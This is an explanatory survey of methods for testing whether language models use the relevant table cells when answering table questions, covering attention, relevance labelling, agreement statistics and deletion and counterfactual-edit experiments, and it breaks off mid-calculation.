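# Testing whether language models use the relevant cells when they reason over tables

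## How a language model reads a table, and what relying on a cell means

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time. At each step it computes, from all the text so far, how likely every possible next fragment is. People use these models on tables of all kinds, from company accounts to election results. A model that answers a question about a table correctly may have found the right cells and used their contents. It may also have read a wrong cell that happened to hold the same value, or reproduced a fact from its training text without using the table at all. The answer alone doesn't show which of these happened. Testing the model on a new table, such as a company's accounts for last quarter, rules out recall because the training text didn't contain those figures.

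### Two tasks and six datasets

Most research on the subject uses one of two tasks. In table question answering, the model receives a table and a question and must return a value or a short list of values. Pasupat and Liang (2015), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, asked crowd workers to write questions about Wikipedia tables that a person could answer from the table alone. They kept an answer only if at least two workers agreed on it. Their dataset, WikiTableQuestions, has 22,033 questions on 2,108 tables, and many of the questions require counting, comparison or arithmetic as well as finding a cell.

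In table fact verification, the model receives a table and a statement and has to judge the statement against the table. *TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) collected 118,275 statements on 16,573 Wikipedia tables and labeled each one either entailed (the table supports the statement) or refuted. It dropped a neutral label because workers did not agree well on when to use it. *INFOTABS* (Gupta, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) kept the neutral label and paired 23,738 statements with 2,540 info-boxes, the summary panels at the side of Wikipedia articles.

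Three further datasets use the more awkward tables found in official and business reports. *HiTab* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) has 10,672 questions on 3,597 tables, nearly all with headers on several levels, so identifying one cell can require two column headers and two row headers. *AIT-QA* (Katsis, Chemmengath and colleagues, 2021) has only 515 questions, on 116 tables from the annual filings of US airlines, but each question is labelled with the cell that holds its answer. *TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) combines tables with the paragraphs around them, and each of its 16,552 questions is labelled with whether the answer lies in the table, the text or both.

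### From a grid to a sequence

The example throughout is a small table of figure skating medals at the Asian Winter Games. It is a trimmed copy of a table that *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used as a worked case.

| Nation | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13 | 9 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 |
| Uzbekistan | 1 | 2 |

Question A is "How many silver medals did Japan win?" Its answer is the number in the cell where Japan's row meets the silver column. Question B is "Which nation won the most gold medals?" To answer it, the model has to compare the numbers in the gold column and then return a name from another column.

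A language model takes in a sequence, so someone has to write the grid out as a line of text first. This step is serialisation. In Markdown, a common plain-text format, the example becomes:

```
| Nation | Gold | Silver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 13 | 9 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 |
| Uzbekistan | 1 | 2 |
```

This keeps the cells of a row close together, so the 10 comes a few characters after "Japan". Columns are harder to follow, since "Silver" is now two full lines away and its only link to the 10 is that both come third on their lines. In *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied lookups like question A and found evidence that models track columns by counting the vertical bars.

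A table can also be written out in HTML, which wraps every cell in tags. Gupta and colleagues also tried using a template to turn each row into a sentence, which produced lines such as "The equipment of Dressage are horse, horse tack." Some early schemes left cells out. Chen and colleagues kept only the columns with entries that matched something in the statement, so that long tables would fit into a model with a short input limit. The model cannot use a cell that serialisation removes, whatever it answers.

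The model then splits the string into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. A bar is usually one token, while a cell like "Uzbekistan" may take several. Wang and colleagues drew samples from four of the datasets, and the average length ranged from 651 tokens for AIT-QA to 1,012 for WikiTableQuestions. The answer to a lookup question therefore depends on a handful of tokens among several hundred others.

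### What attention computes

Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that appears in many of these studies, has 32 layers. Each layer adds to the vector twice. First, attention adds information from other tokens. Then a feed-forward network, a small neural network that works on each position separately, adds its output. Researchers call the running total at a position the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, writes one token, and repeats the process with that token included.

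Attention is the only one of these steps that moves information between positions. If the 10 in Japan's row is to influence an answer written later, attention has to carry it there, directly or by way of tokens in between. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. In one head, the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

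Here $x_i$ is the vector of the token that gathers information, and $x_j$ is the vector of a token it may gather from. The matrix $W_Q$ turns $x_i$ into a query, and $W_K$ turns $x_j$ into a key. Their dot product is a single number, the score, which is large when the query and key point in similar directions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in the key, stops the scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights token $i$ gives out lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Llama models and Qwen models, another widely studied open family, also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the score also depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

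Suppose that, at the end of question A, some head considers just three tokens, the 7, the 10 and the 2, and computes scores of 1, 3 and 1. The weights come out at about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. The head then adds up what it has gathered:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines which part of a token's vector the head passes on. Here the output is mostly a transformed copy of whatever the vector at the 10 contains. But a token's contribution is its weight times its transformed vector, so even a token with a weight of 0.79 contributes almost nothing if its transformed vector is close to zero. This is one of several objections to treating attention as an explanation. Every head in every layer also has a weight for each pair of tokens, so any single score for a cell depends on how one combines these weights.

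The condition $j \le i$ under the sum means that a token can gather information only from itself and earlier tokens. This is left-to-right attention, and nearly all current language models use it. In the example, the 13 can gather information from the earlier header "Gold", but not the reverse. The order of table and question matters for the same reason. Wang and colleagues put the table first, so the vectors at the table tokens are exactly the same whether question A or question B follows, and the model can select cells only afterwards, at the question and answer tokens. If the question comes first, the vectors at the table tokens can already depend on it.

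Papers are not always clear about whether the table or the question comes first in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues put the table first in their definition of the prompt, but their opening figure shows the question first. One of their main results fits only the question-first order. They ran the model twice, changing only the question, and swapped internal states between the runs. In the middle layers, swapping the states at the target cell affected the answer. If the table had come first, a left-to-right model would have computed the same states at that cell in both runs, so swapping them would have had no effect.

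With bidirectional attention, each token gathers information from the whole input, including the tokens after it. BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, works this way, and so did the table models that followed it. Herzig, Nowak and colleagues (2020) built *TAPAS* by extending BERT with extra vectors that mark each token's row and column. They trained it on 6.2 million Wikipedia tables before teaching it to answer questions. TAPAS answers by selecting cells rather than writing text. It assigns each cell a probability, selects the cells in one column that score above 0.5, and chooses an operation to apply to them (sum, count, average or none). For question A, a correct run selects the cell containing 10 and no operation, and anyone can inspect the selection.

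Even there, the model could get the right answer from the wrong cells. When the answer was a computed number, the training data included the number but not the cells used to compute it. Herzig and colleagues point out that this leaves many wrong ways to reach the answer. For example, if the answer is 5, counting any five cells produces it.

TAPAS reached 48.7% accuracy on WikiTableQuestions, against 37.1% for the original system of Pasupat and Liang. Models that write out their answers have since scored higher. The best of the 16 open models that Wang and colleagues tested got 64.6% right on a sample of 500 of the same questions. These models do not produce a list of selected cells, so finding out which cells they used requires separate tests.

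### Four claims about one cell

Consider question A and the cell that holds the 10. Writing about table models often runs together four claims about such a cell:

- The model attends to the cell. Some head gives the cell's tokens a large attention weight.
- The model's internal state encodes the cell. A simple classifier, trained on the model's vectors, can recover the 10 from them.
- The model's answer relies on the cell. If someone changed the cell's content, the answer would change.
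- The model's answer is correct.

For the third claim, a test of reliance has to change a cell in a way that should change the answer. With question B, changing China's 13 to 12 leaves China in first place, so a model that faithfully compares the whole column will still answer "China". Changing the 13 to 5 puts Japan ahead, so the model's answer should change.

All four claims hold when a model looks up the 10 and reports it. The table below shows other things that could happen with question A, and which claims hold in each case.

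| What the model does | Attends to the 10 | Encodes the 10 | Relies on the 10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to the cell, but gives an answer of 10 that it recalls from training | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Attends to the cell, but reports Japan's gold medals, 7 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Adds Japan's two numbers and answers 17 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Copies the 10 into a line of working, then answers from that line | hardly, at the moment of answering | yes | yes | yes |
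| Never receives Japan's row because the input was too long, but recalls 10 | no | no | no | yes |

Models could answer many standard test questions by recalling their training data instead of reading the table. WikiTableQuestions, TabFact and InfoTabS all draw on Wikipedia, and Katsis and colleagues noted in 2021 that developers often train table models on Wikipedia too. *Joint Verification and Reranking for Open Fact Checking Over Tables* (2020) describes a system that searches for a suitable table and then judges a TabFact statement against it. Searching about 3 million Wikipedia tables, the system scored at best 57.5%, compared with about 50% for random guessing, and the paper leaves open whether background information explains the result. The model was much weaker than today's, and the figure doesn't show how often current models rely on recall. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem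 by filling their tables with random values, which no model could have seen in training.

A model can also be right without the table because the wording of the statement hints at the answer. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work on judging statements against ordinary text, in which classifiers that saw only the statement still scored well. Words like "not" appeared more often in false statements. To guard against this, Gupta and colleagues had experts reverse the label of test statements by changing as few words as possible, about two per statement. Third, a model can be right by coincidence. In the full medal table, Japan has 7 gold medals and 7 bronze, so a model that reads the gold column when asked about bronze still gives the right answer.

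Models often attend to the right cell and still answer incorrectly. For 200 lookup questions, Wang and colleagues listed the 20 cells that received the most attention in layers 10 to 15, where attention within the table is most concentrated. When the correct cell was among these 20, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 65.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 71.2%. Twenty is a generous cut-off, since all twelve cells in the example table, including headers, would make the list.

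A model that writes out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) is the most likely to rely on a cell that it attends to only a little while answering. Wang and colleagues measured attention to the table from the final answer tokens only. In the middle and late layers, this attention was slightly lower with written reasoning than without, although accuracy rose (from 62.2% to 67.2% for Qwen2.5-7B). They suggest that the reasoning had already extracted the relevant facts from the table, so the answer tokens could attend to the nearby text instead. If so, checking attention only at the last step would miss a cell that the answer depends on.

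The claim that a state encodes a cell is the weakest of the four, because it can be true of cells that are irrelevant to the question. When the table comes first, the vector at the 10 is the same under both questions. It therefore encodes Japan's silver medals equally well under question B, which asks which nation won the most gold, even though changing that number should not affect the answer. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between encoding information and using it in Qwen3-4B. Simple classifiers could read a cell's column number with high accuracy from the vectors at its own tokens. Yet when the researchers swapped the output of the 20 attention heads most associated with this information between two runs, the effect on the answer was 0.025, on a scale where 1 means a complete switch. Heads picked in the same way at the vertical bars and line breaks had an effect of 0.958. For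 row numbers, the effects were 0.006 and 0.527. The experiment tested a cell's position, not its contents, but the model clearly held information at the cell tokens that those heads did little to turn into an answer.

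## Deciding which cells are relevant

Before anyone can test whether a model used the relevant cells, someone has to write down which cells those are. Researchers choose between three rules. The narrowest is to mark only the cell that holds the answer, as the makers of AIT-QA did. A wider rule adds the row and column headers that locate that cell. Under the widest, the annotator marks every cell that a correct procedure has to inspect. For the medal table, the rules give these labels:

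| Rule | Question A (Japan's silver medals) | Question B (most gold medals) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cell only | 10 | China |
| Answer cell and its headers | 10, Japan, Silver | China, Nation |
| Every cell to inspect | 10, Japan, Silver | 13, 7, 1, Gold, China, Nation |

The choice makes little difference to question A, but it decides the result for question B. Both narrower rules make the 13, 7 and 1 irrelevant, although a model has to compare them to answer the question. Suppose a model that compares them properly gives 25% of its attention to each number, 15% to the "China" cell, and 5% each to the headers "Gold" and "Nation". Under the widest rule, all of this attention falls on relevant cells, but if only "China" counts, 85% looks misplaced. A model that skipped the gold column and recalled that China usually wins would score better, as long as it attended to the name it was about to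 write.

For a borderline cell, it helps to ask whether changing that cell alone could change the correct answer. Raising Uzbekistan's 1 to 20 would change the answer to question B, so the 1 is relevant even though it is the smallest number in the column. Renaming Japan or Uzbekistan would not change the answer, so those two names are not relevant.

Annotators need a quicker test of relevance. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 9*, ran a competition on checking statements against tables from scientific articles. They defined the relevant cells as the smallest set that would let a person judge the statement with every other cell blurred out. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, defined relevance for whole rows of InfoTabs by the effect of deleting them. If a table supports or contradicts a statement, deleting a relevant row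 should leave the statement undecided, and deleting an irrelevant row should change nothing. For example, in their info-box for the album *Breakfast in America*, the genre and length rows are both relevant to the statement that it is a pop album lasting 46 minutes.

Blurring and deleting give different labels for question B. If Uzbekistan's row is deleted, the table still shows China ahead of Japan, so the row looks irrelevant. If the 1 in that row is blurred instead, a reader can't tell whether Uzbekistan beat China, so the cell looks relevant. Deletion suits info-boxes, where each row holds a separate fact about one subject, better than tables where the answer depends on comparing rows.

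Researchers must decide separately whether header cells are relevant. *Volta at SemEval-2021 Task 9* (2021) describes a competition entry built on TAPAS, which makes no predictions for header cells. The entry's developers therefore marked a column's header as relevant whenever the model had selected any cell in that column. Datasets also differ in which other cells they treat as relevant. In *FREB-TQA*, Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2024) combined several datasets into one set of robustness tests. Every relevant cell in the TAT-QA part holds a number, so the text that identifies a row doesn't count. In the WikiTableQuestions part, 70% of the relevant cells hold something other than a number. An attention score averaged over the two parts would mix different ideas of relevance.

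### Where the labels come from

People can work out what a question is asking, but marking cells is slow and they don't always agree. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues first tried crowd workers and found the quality too low, so three of the authors marked the evidence themselves. In a trial on 102 statements, all three agreed completely on 92. On five they disagreed about how the table related to the statement, and on the other five they agreed about that but marked different cells. *ToTTo* (2020), a dataset for training models to describe tables in words, had three annotators highlight the cells a sentence was based on. All three chose exactly the same set 74% of the time.

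Some of these disagreements have no right answer, because more than one set of cells is enough. Take the statement "Every nation won more gold medals than silver." Japan's row disproves it (7 against 10), and so does Uzbekistan's (1 against 2). A model that uses only Japan's row is correct, but it appears to have read the wrong cells if the annotator marked only Uzbekistan's. The labelling form that Wang, Mahajan and colleagues used had a box to tick when two or more conflicting sets of cells related to a statement. Deletion tests fail in this case because removing either row leaves the other to disprove the statement, so neither row counts as relevant. The fairest remedy is to store every sufficient set and compare the model with whichever one it matches best. Merging the sets into one list is easier, but then a model that used only one set appears to have missed the rest of the evidence.

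A program can do the marking if someone has already written the question as a database query. Researchers call such a reference query a gold query. In SQL, the usual language for databases, question A becomes:

```
SELECT Silver FROM medals WHERE Nation = 'Japan'
```

To answer this, a simple database checks every name in the Nation column and then returns the 10. If every cell it reads counts as relevant, "China" and "Uzbekistan" are relevant to a question about Japan. One fix is to count only cells in the rows that pass the filter. But the query for question B sorts the nations by gold medals and keeps the top one, so this fix would exclude the 7 and the 1, which are needed for the comparison. A query can also return the right answer using the wrong condition. Asking for the silver medals of whichever nation won 7 golds also returns 10, but the labels would then include the 7 and leave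 out "Japan".

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues used a related shortcut to produce training data. They filled in templates for claims, such as that a value is the highest in its column, and for some templates they could generate the evidence by rule. This gave them more than 16 million cell labels on 1,980 tables. The method depends on software that separates headers from data, so its mistakes carry over into the labels.

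The third source is a language model whose labels people then check. Zhou and colleagues took their WikiTableQuestions labels from earlier work that had used a language model, so they tested whether the labels were valid. GPT-3.5, by now an old model, answered 42.1% of these questions correctly with the full table and 7.0% with no table. With only the relevant cells removed, it still answered 16.5% correctly, so the labels may have missed some of the evidence. On TAT-QA, whose labels came with the dataset, the three figures were 36.2%, 0% and 1.7%. The comparison is weak evidence at best about label quality, because a model can often guess an answer from the names left in a Wikipedia table, while many TAT-QA answers have to be calculated.

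### The TABALIGN labels

Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Table to Cell*, combined human and model labelling on a larger scale, drawing on eight datasets. They needed the labels for TABALIGN, a system that compares a model's attention with a planned list of cells.

Annotators first marked the relevant cells by hand in 100 tables, each paired with a question. They looked for the smallest set of cells one must attend to in order to reason correctly, and settled disagreements by majority vote. This rule is the widest of the three. The researchers compared sets of labels using intersection over union, which is the number of cells in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The annotators' agreement on this measure exceeded 0.90 on a subset held back for checking.

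The researchers next tested five GPT models on 20 of the hand-marked WikiTableQuestions examples. GPT-5 came closest to the human labels, at 0.82, and GPT-5.1 did worst, at 0.58. All five had higher precision (the share of the marked cells that were relevant) than recall (the share of the relevant cells that the model marked), with GPT-5 at 94% and 85%. The models therefore typically erred by leaving out a relevant cell. This is the more harmful mistake for a question like B, because a list without the 1 still looks sensible.

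GPT-5 then drafted labels for about 200 tables per dataset, with the hand-marked tables as examples in its prompt. People reviewed every draft, and the researchers discarded and regenerated any that scored below 0.70, until they had 1,600. A draft can omit a relevant cell and still pass if the list is long enough. Question B has six relevant cells, so a draft that omits Uzbekistan's 1 scores 5/6, or 0.83, and passes unless a reviewer corrects it. Omitting one of Question A's three relevant cells lowers the score to 0.67, which fails.

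### Reading the agreement figures

Kwok and colleagues wanted to show that labelling which cells are relevant is easier than a common alternative, judging whether each step of a model's reasoning is correct. They had GPT-5 do both and compared its answers with human-checked labels. GPT-5 agreed with those labels on 93.0% of 76,157 cells (Cohen's kappa 0.68) and 73.2% of reasoning steps (kappa 0.48).

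Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same overall proportion of labels but handed them out at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The published figures are enough to recover $p_e$:

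$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.930 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.78$$

So the two sets of cell labels would have agreed about 78% of the time by chance. It is this high because most cells are irrelevant, and two labellers who rarely mark anything will agree on most cells whatever they mark. If GPT-5 and the reference labels mark the same proportion of cells, a chance agreement of 78% means that each marks about one cell in eight. Out of every 1,000 cells, the labels then divide like this:

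| | Relevant in the reference | Irrelevant in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 marks it relevant | 90 | 35 |
| GPT-5 marks it irrelevant | 35 | 840 |

Of the 930 agreements, 840 are on cells that neither side marked relevant. At least one side marked the other 160 cells relevant, and both marked only 90 of those, or 56%. A program that called every cell irrelevant would agree with the reference 87.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0. Raw agreement of 93% is only 5.5 points higher, so it is a poor measure of whether a labeller can find the relevant cells. Precision and recall on those cells are more informative.

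For reasoning steps, the same calculation gives a chance agreement of about 48%, so the two raw percentages have very different baselines. Kappa is still higher for cells, but both figures are probably inflated. GPT-5 had drafted the cell labels, though not the step labels, that the researchers later compared it with, and this probably raised its agreement on cells. For steps, people labelled 360 and marked 46.9% of them "unsure", and the researchers calculated agreement only on the remaining 190. Leaving out these hard cases probably raised the agreement on steps. The large share of "unsure" labels is perhaps better evidence for the researchers' claim than the gap in agreement.

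The share of cells that are relevant depends on the dataset and the rule used to define relevance. In the competition test set of Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 11% of the labelled cells were relevant. The median table in *ToTTo* has 87 cells, and the median number highlighted is 3. Requiring an identical set is a demanding test when there are so few cells to find. The annotators who matched exactly 74% of the time still had a kappa of 0.856 (the Fleiss version, for more than two people). Relevant cells are even rarer if only answer cells count. The questions that Zhou and colleagues used to test reliance on relevant cells average 1.05 answer cells, in tables averaging 21 rows and almost 6 columns.

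Two datasets can therefore have similar raw agreement but quite different kappas. In the TABALIGN study, raw agreement on cells was 92.5% for MMQA, whose questions require several steps, and 93.6% for FeTaQA, whose answers are full sentences. Kappa was 0.55 for MMQA and 0.73 for FeTaQA.

On two of the eight datasets, TabMWP and InfoTabs, agreement was higher for steps than for cells. On TabMWP, a collection of school maths problems, it was 84.0% for steps and 78.1% for cells, with kappas of 0.68 and 0.56. Some TabMWP tables have as few as four cells, and chance agreement on cells was only about 50%, as it would be if half of them were relevant. On InfoTabs, agreement was 10.6 percentage points lower for cells than for steps, with kappas of 0.42 and 0.75. Kwok and colleagues attribute both reversals to unusually simple steps, which involve picking a short label in InfoTabs and following an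 arithmetic template in TabMWP. They may be right, but 190 steps over eight datasets is about 24 each, so one judgement changes a dataset's step agreement by roughly four percentage points. The reversal is therefore equivalent to one or two judgements on TabMWP and two or three on InfoTabs.

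## Changing the table and watching the answer

Once someone has labelled the relevant cells, the most direct test of reliance is to change the table, ask the same question again and compare the two answers. The test uses only the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out. It therefore works on closed models, whose developers sell access without releasing the internals. Researchers use five kinds of change. For question A, "How many silver medals did Japan win?", a model that relies on the relevant cells should respond like this:

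| Change | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a relevant cell | Blank out Japan's 10 | The table doesn't give the number |
| Edit a relevant cell counterfactually | Change Japan's 10 to 14 | 14 |
| Edit an irrelevant cell | Change Uzbekistan's 2 to 5 | 10 |
| Reorder rows or columns | Put Uzbekistan first, or silver before gold | 10 |
| Remove the table | Send only the question | There is no table to answer from |

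Another edit swaps the headers "Gold" and "Silver" but leaves the numbers in place. The correct answer is then 7, so this edit tests whether the model relies on the header or just expects silver medals in the third column.

### Changing Japan's 10 to 14

Suppose a model answers 10 when given the original table. If it answers 14 after the edit, it relies on the edited cell. If it still answers 10, the number came from the training text or another part of the table.

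It is easy to overlook other parts of the table, such as the Total row at the end of many medal tables. Here the silver total would be 21, so a model could subtract China's 9 and Uzbekistan's 2 to get 10, even if Japan's cell were blank. The Total row also interferes with the counterfactual edit. With 14 in Japan's cell, the column adds up to 25, so a table that still gives 21 contradicts itself, and a model that answers 10 may have relied on the total. Whoever edits the table has to change the total to 25 as well, or leave the Total row out of both versions.

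Changing the 10 to 14 is a good test because 14 appears nowhere else in the table and is a believable number of medals. If the new value were 9, a model that read China's row by mistake would also give the expected answer. If it were 14,000, the model might treat it as a typo and answer from memory, so the result would be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary tables.

Wrong answers can show which cells a model uses. A model that adds Japan's gold and silver medals answers 17 before the edit and 21 after it, which shows that it relies on the edited cell even though both answers are wrong. A model that reports Japan's gold medals answers 7 both times, and editing the 7 would then confirm which cell it used. A test that records only "right" or "wrong" would miss both errors. Many models also generate text partly at random, so an answer can change without an edit. Running the original table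 several times shows how often that happens.

Published studies mostly report exact match, the share of questions on which the model's answer is identical to the expected one. Some add the variation percentage, which counts changes on individual questions:

$$\text{VP} = \frac{C2W + W2C}{N}$$

Here $C2W$ is the number of questions that went from correct to wrong after the edit, $W2C$ is the number that went from wrong to correct, and $N$ is the total number of questions. If 10 questions out of 100 go from correct to wrong and another 10 go from wrong to correct, exact match stays the same but the variation percentage is 20%. After a counterfactual edit, "correct" means giving the new answer, so a model that answers every question correctly before and after the edits has a variation percentage of zero.

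### Deleting the evidence

In 2021, Gupta and colleagues ran deletion tests on RoBERTa, a text encoder of the BERT family. The model was trained on InfoTabs to label statements about info-boxes as entailed, contradicted or neutral. It labelled 74.9% of statements in the standard test set correctly, compared with 84.0% for people. A version given only the statements still labelled 60.5% correctly.

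The researchers first deleted rows regardless of relevance. This test catches only gross errors, because an entailed statement may correctly stay entailed or become neutral, depending on whether the deleted row mattered. Only a switch to "contradicted" is clearly a mistake. The model made that mistake on 6.0% of the statements it had called entailed, and it switched 3.3% of those it had called contradicted to entailed. It also changed 4.5% of its neutral labels, which should never change when information is removed.

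Crowd workers then marked the relevant rows, and Gupta and colleagues deleted them. Without those rows, every entailed or contradicted label should have become neutral, but 75.8% of the entailed labels and 78.6% of the contradicted ones did not. Most of these did not change at all.

The researchers counted the model as relying on a row if deleting that row changed the model's label, and they compared these rows with the ones the workers had chosen as relevant. Across 4,600 pairs of statement and info-box, the model relied on all the relevant rows in 27% of cases and on some of them in 21%. In the remaining 52% it relied on the wrong rows or on none. It labelled 70% of the statements correctly, but it labelled only 21% correctly while relying on all the relevant rows.

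Gupta and colleagues concluded that the model had ignored the info-box altogether in 46% of the pairs. They are probably right about many of these pairs, given how well the statement-only version did. But deleting one row at a time can't establish this, because another row may hold enough evidence on its own, as when a table lists both a person's date of birth and their age. Deleting every relevant row at once avoids this problem.

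Later systems that produce an answer, instead of choosing among three labels, depended much more on the relevant cells. Zhou and colleagues tested six of them on 1,562 questions from WikiTableQuestions that require comparing or combining cells. TAPEX and OmniTab were trained specifically to write answers from tables, while TAPAS selects cells. Binder has GPT-3.5 write a query, which a program then runs on the table. The other two are GPT-3.5 with three worked examples in its prompt and a small Llama 2 model that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) for the task. The table gives exact match scores in percent.

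| System | Full table | Relevant cells removed | Whole table removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX | 52.3 | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| OmniTab | 58.1 | 12.6 | 7.8 |
| TAPAS | 47.0 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| Binder | 45.7 | 11.6 | 6.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.1 | 16.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama 2 | 35.9 | 11.9 | 7.4 |

Part of the contrast with RoBERTa comes from the task, because a model choosing among three labels will often be right without evidence, while one that has to produce a name or number rarely will. Still, every system scored higher with only the relevant cells removed than with no table, perhaps because the remaining cells made guessing easier. In question B, "Which nation won the most gold medals?", deleting the gold numbers leaves three names, so a random pick is right a third of the time.

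The answers that models still get right after deletion are worth reading. When Zhou and colleagues removed the relevant information from TAT-QA examples, TAPEX and OmniTab still answered some questions correctly, and the answer to every one was "2019". The models had apparently learned in training that this was a common answer.

Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2025) studied larger open models in *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*. The detailed figures come from an earlier version of the paper, which covers twelve Llama, Mistral and Mixtral models released between July 2023 and April 2024. On WikiTableQuestions, the six models with more than 40 billion parameters averaged an exact match of 0.36 with the original table, 0.07 with the answer deleted from it and 0.06 with no table. The prompt allowed only a final answer in a fixed form, so a model had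 no accepted way to reply that the answer was missing.

A score of 0.06 is about 12 of the 204 questions. On TAT-QA, which uses financial tables, the same models scored 0.01 without a table. Bhandari and colleagues suspect that the models already knew some of the Wikipedia answers. This is plausible, although the calculated answers in TAT-QA are also harder to guess.

A low score without the table doesn't rule out recall when the table is there, because removing the table removes the cues for recall along with the evidence. Nobody could answer "Who received the fewest votes?" without knowing which election it refers to. With the table in the prompt, the candidates' names may identify the election, and a model trained on text about it could then recall who came last.

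### Writing in a different answer

A counterfactual edit keeps those cues in place and changes only the answer. Gupta and colleagues made such edits in two ways. First, they swapped values between info-boxes and moved the matching statements too. For example, the album *Breakfast in America* received the 125-minute length of the film *Bridesmaids*, along with the statement that it runs for over three hours. That statement is false for both the film and the altered album, so the correct label stays the same. Second, three annotators edited info-boxes by hand to flip the correct label. The table shows accuracy in percent on statements from the standard test set, excluding neutral ones.

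| Model | Original | Edited, same label | Edited, flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees statement and info-box | 72.0 | 69.7 | 44.0 |
| Sees only the statement | 60.9 | 58.2 | 27.7 |

The model's accuracy hardly fell on the edits that kept the label, but this doesn't show that it uses the info-box, because the statement-only version, which never sees one, held up just as well. The problem appears when an edit flips the label, because a model that relies on the statement's wording then gets the wrong answer. A cross-check found that 86.6% of the annotators' new labels were right, so even a perfect reader would have scored about 87%, and labeling errors explain only part of the fall to 44.0%.

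Editing the statements instead of the info-boxes gave a similar result. Accuracy was 68.9% on the original statements and 69.6% after edits that kept the label. After edits that reversed the label, such as changing the album's length from 46 minutes to 56, accuracy fell to 51.5%.

The share of failures caused by memorised facts is harder to determine. In 33.1% of the hand-edited cases, the full model was right on the original and wrong after the edit, and the statement-only version was also right on the original. In another 11.8%, the full model failed in the same way, but the statement-only version was wrong on the original. Gupta and colleagues attributed the second group of failures to knowledge from training, because the wording alone had not led the model to the original label.

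Yet the reverse happened almost as often. In 11.4% of cases, the statement-only version and the full model were both wrong on the original, but the full model was right after the edit. Wording could explain this, because a cue that points to the wrong label points to the right one once the label flips. Memory and wording therefore favor opposite labels in these cases, and the comparison can't show how often the model relied on memory.

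Gupta and colleagues then tried to fix the failures by fine-tuning the model on up to 300 edited examples. Training on 300 counterfactual info-boxes raised accuracy on flipped labels from 44.0% to 52.1%, but lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set from 74.9% to 67.3%. Training on 300 edited statements raised accuracy on reversed statements from 51.5% to 57.5%, but lowered ordinary test accuracy to 67.2%. The researchers suspect that the model had been relying on patterns in the original data that the edited examples broke.

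For questions with open answers, Zhou and colleagues separated the effect of changing the answer from the effect of editing the table. Their annotators cut each table down to the part needed for the calculation or comparison, then changed one or two values, once so that the correct answer changed and once so that it didn't. In question B, changing China's 13 to 5 would change the answer, while changing it to 12 would not. On WikiTableQuestions, GPT-3.5 had a variation percentage of 23.2% when the answer changed and 8.8% when it didn't. The gap of 14.4 points is a better measure of failure to follow an edit than 23.2% alone. The gap was 26.1 points for Llama 2 and only 6.6 for Binder, which makes sense because GPT-3.5 only writes Binder's query, and a program then reads the cells.

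Cutting the tables down by itself raised GPT-3.5's exact match from 38.9% to 51.7%, so the extra cells had been causing many wrong answers. Tests that edit an irrelevant cell can miss this failure, because a model can keep the same answer after every small edit and still do worse when the table has many irrelevant cells.

Bhandari and colleagues replaced the answer in the table with a false one of the same type. In a list of athletics results, for example, they changed the venue of the 1998 Asian Games from "Bangkok, Thailand" to "Beijing". The larger models gave the new answer to 0.21 of the questions, compared with an exact match of 0.36 on the original tables. When the replacement was a meaningless string of letters, digits and symbols, they gave it only 0.14 of the time. Memory of the true answer doesn't easily explain the difference between 0.21 and 0.14, because that answer was missing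 from the table in both cases. The meaningless string probably did worse because it looks like damaged data, which a sensible reader might not give as an answer.

Another weakness is that ChatGPT wrote the false answers from the question alone. This does no harm for a lookup such as question A, but it can make the expected answer wrong when a question requires comparing cells. Suppose the question is "What is the highest number of gold medals won by any nation?" and ChatGPT suggests 5. Replacing China's 13 with 5 makes Japan's 7 the correct answer, but the test still counts 5 as correct, so a model that compares the column properly gets no credit.

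The variation percentage raises a doubt about the whole comparison. For the edits that kept the data type, it was 0.40, while exact match fell by 0.14. Together these figures imply that about 27% of questions went from correct to wrong and 13% from wrong to correct. It is odd that so many went from wrong to correct, because a model that couldn't find "Bangkok, Thailand" has no obvious reason to find "Beijing" in the same cell. If success on the original table had no connection with success on the edited one, the expected variation percentage would be

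$$0.36 \times 0.79 + 0.64 \times 0.21 \approx 0.42$$

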